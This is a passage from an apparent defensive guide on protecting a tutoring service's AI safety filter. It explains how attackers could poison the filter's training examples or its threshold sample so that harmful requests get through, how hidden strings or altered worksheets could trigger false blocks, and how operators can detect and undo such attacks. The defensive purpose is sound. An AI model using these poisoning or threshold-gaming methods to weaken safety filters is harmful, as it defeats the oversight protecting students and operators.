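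The operator should also record which account sent each example, who confirmed it, and which variants were generated from it. If an account later proves malicious, the operator can delete its examples and their variants, then retrain from a clean starting model. The operator can also retrain without a suspicious source and compare the two filters' verdicts, which may take only a few hours with a small filter.

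Limiting how many examples each source can supply makes poisoning harder. If the service accepts at most five examples per account, an attacker who wants to supply 200 of 4,000 examples needs 40 accounts. If accounts are free and anonymous, the service should set the limit per school instead.

Thresholds need the same protection. Only about 20 of 20,000 harmless prompts determine a threshold of this kind, so an attacker who slips 40 harmful prompts into the sample could raise the threshold enough that the filter allows similar requests. Someone should read the 50 or so highest-scoring prompts before the new threshold goes live.

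### False positives caused on purpose

Attackers can also disrupt a service without getting any harmful answers by triggering its filter, for example with hidden strings like those that triggered Llama Guard 3. If the tutoring service's teachers share worksheets, one altered worksheet could lock out whole classes.

Automatic penalties can make this worse. If the tutoring service sends all students' requests to OpenAI under one identity, a few students who deliberately trigger the filter could lead OpenAI to suspect the whole service. OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier for each end user so that it can restrict only the person responsible. The service should have a person check the flagged messages before it suspends a student, because the text that triggered the filter may have come from someone else's document.

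To detect such an attack, the service can count blocks for each shared template or document. At a normal block rate of 0.05%, a worksheet that students use 200 times should cause 0.1 blocks on average. Twenty blocks would be too many to plausibly attribute to chance. The service can then run the template through the filter without any student's text. If the template alone triggers a block, the service can withdraw it without loosening the filter. The service should still check complete requests when deciding what to block, because attackers sometimes split a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately.

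Many wrongful blocks can also pressure the operator to raise the blocking threshold, which may be what the attacker wants. Before loosening the filter, the operator should check how many separate accounts and documents the complaints involve. If 500 blocks come from unrelated lessons, there is good reason to change the filter, but if they all come from one worksheet, the operator should replace the worksheet instead.
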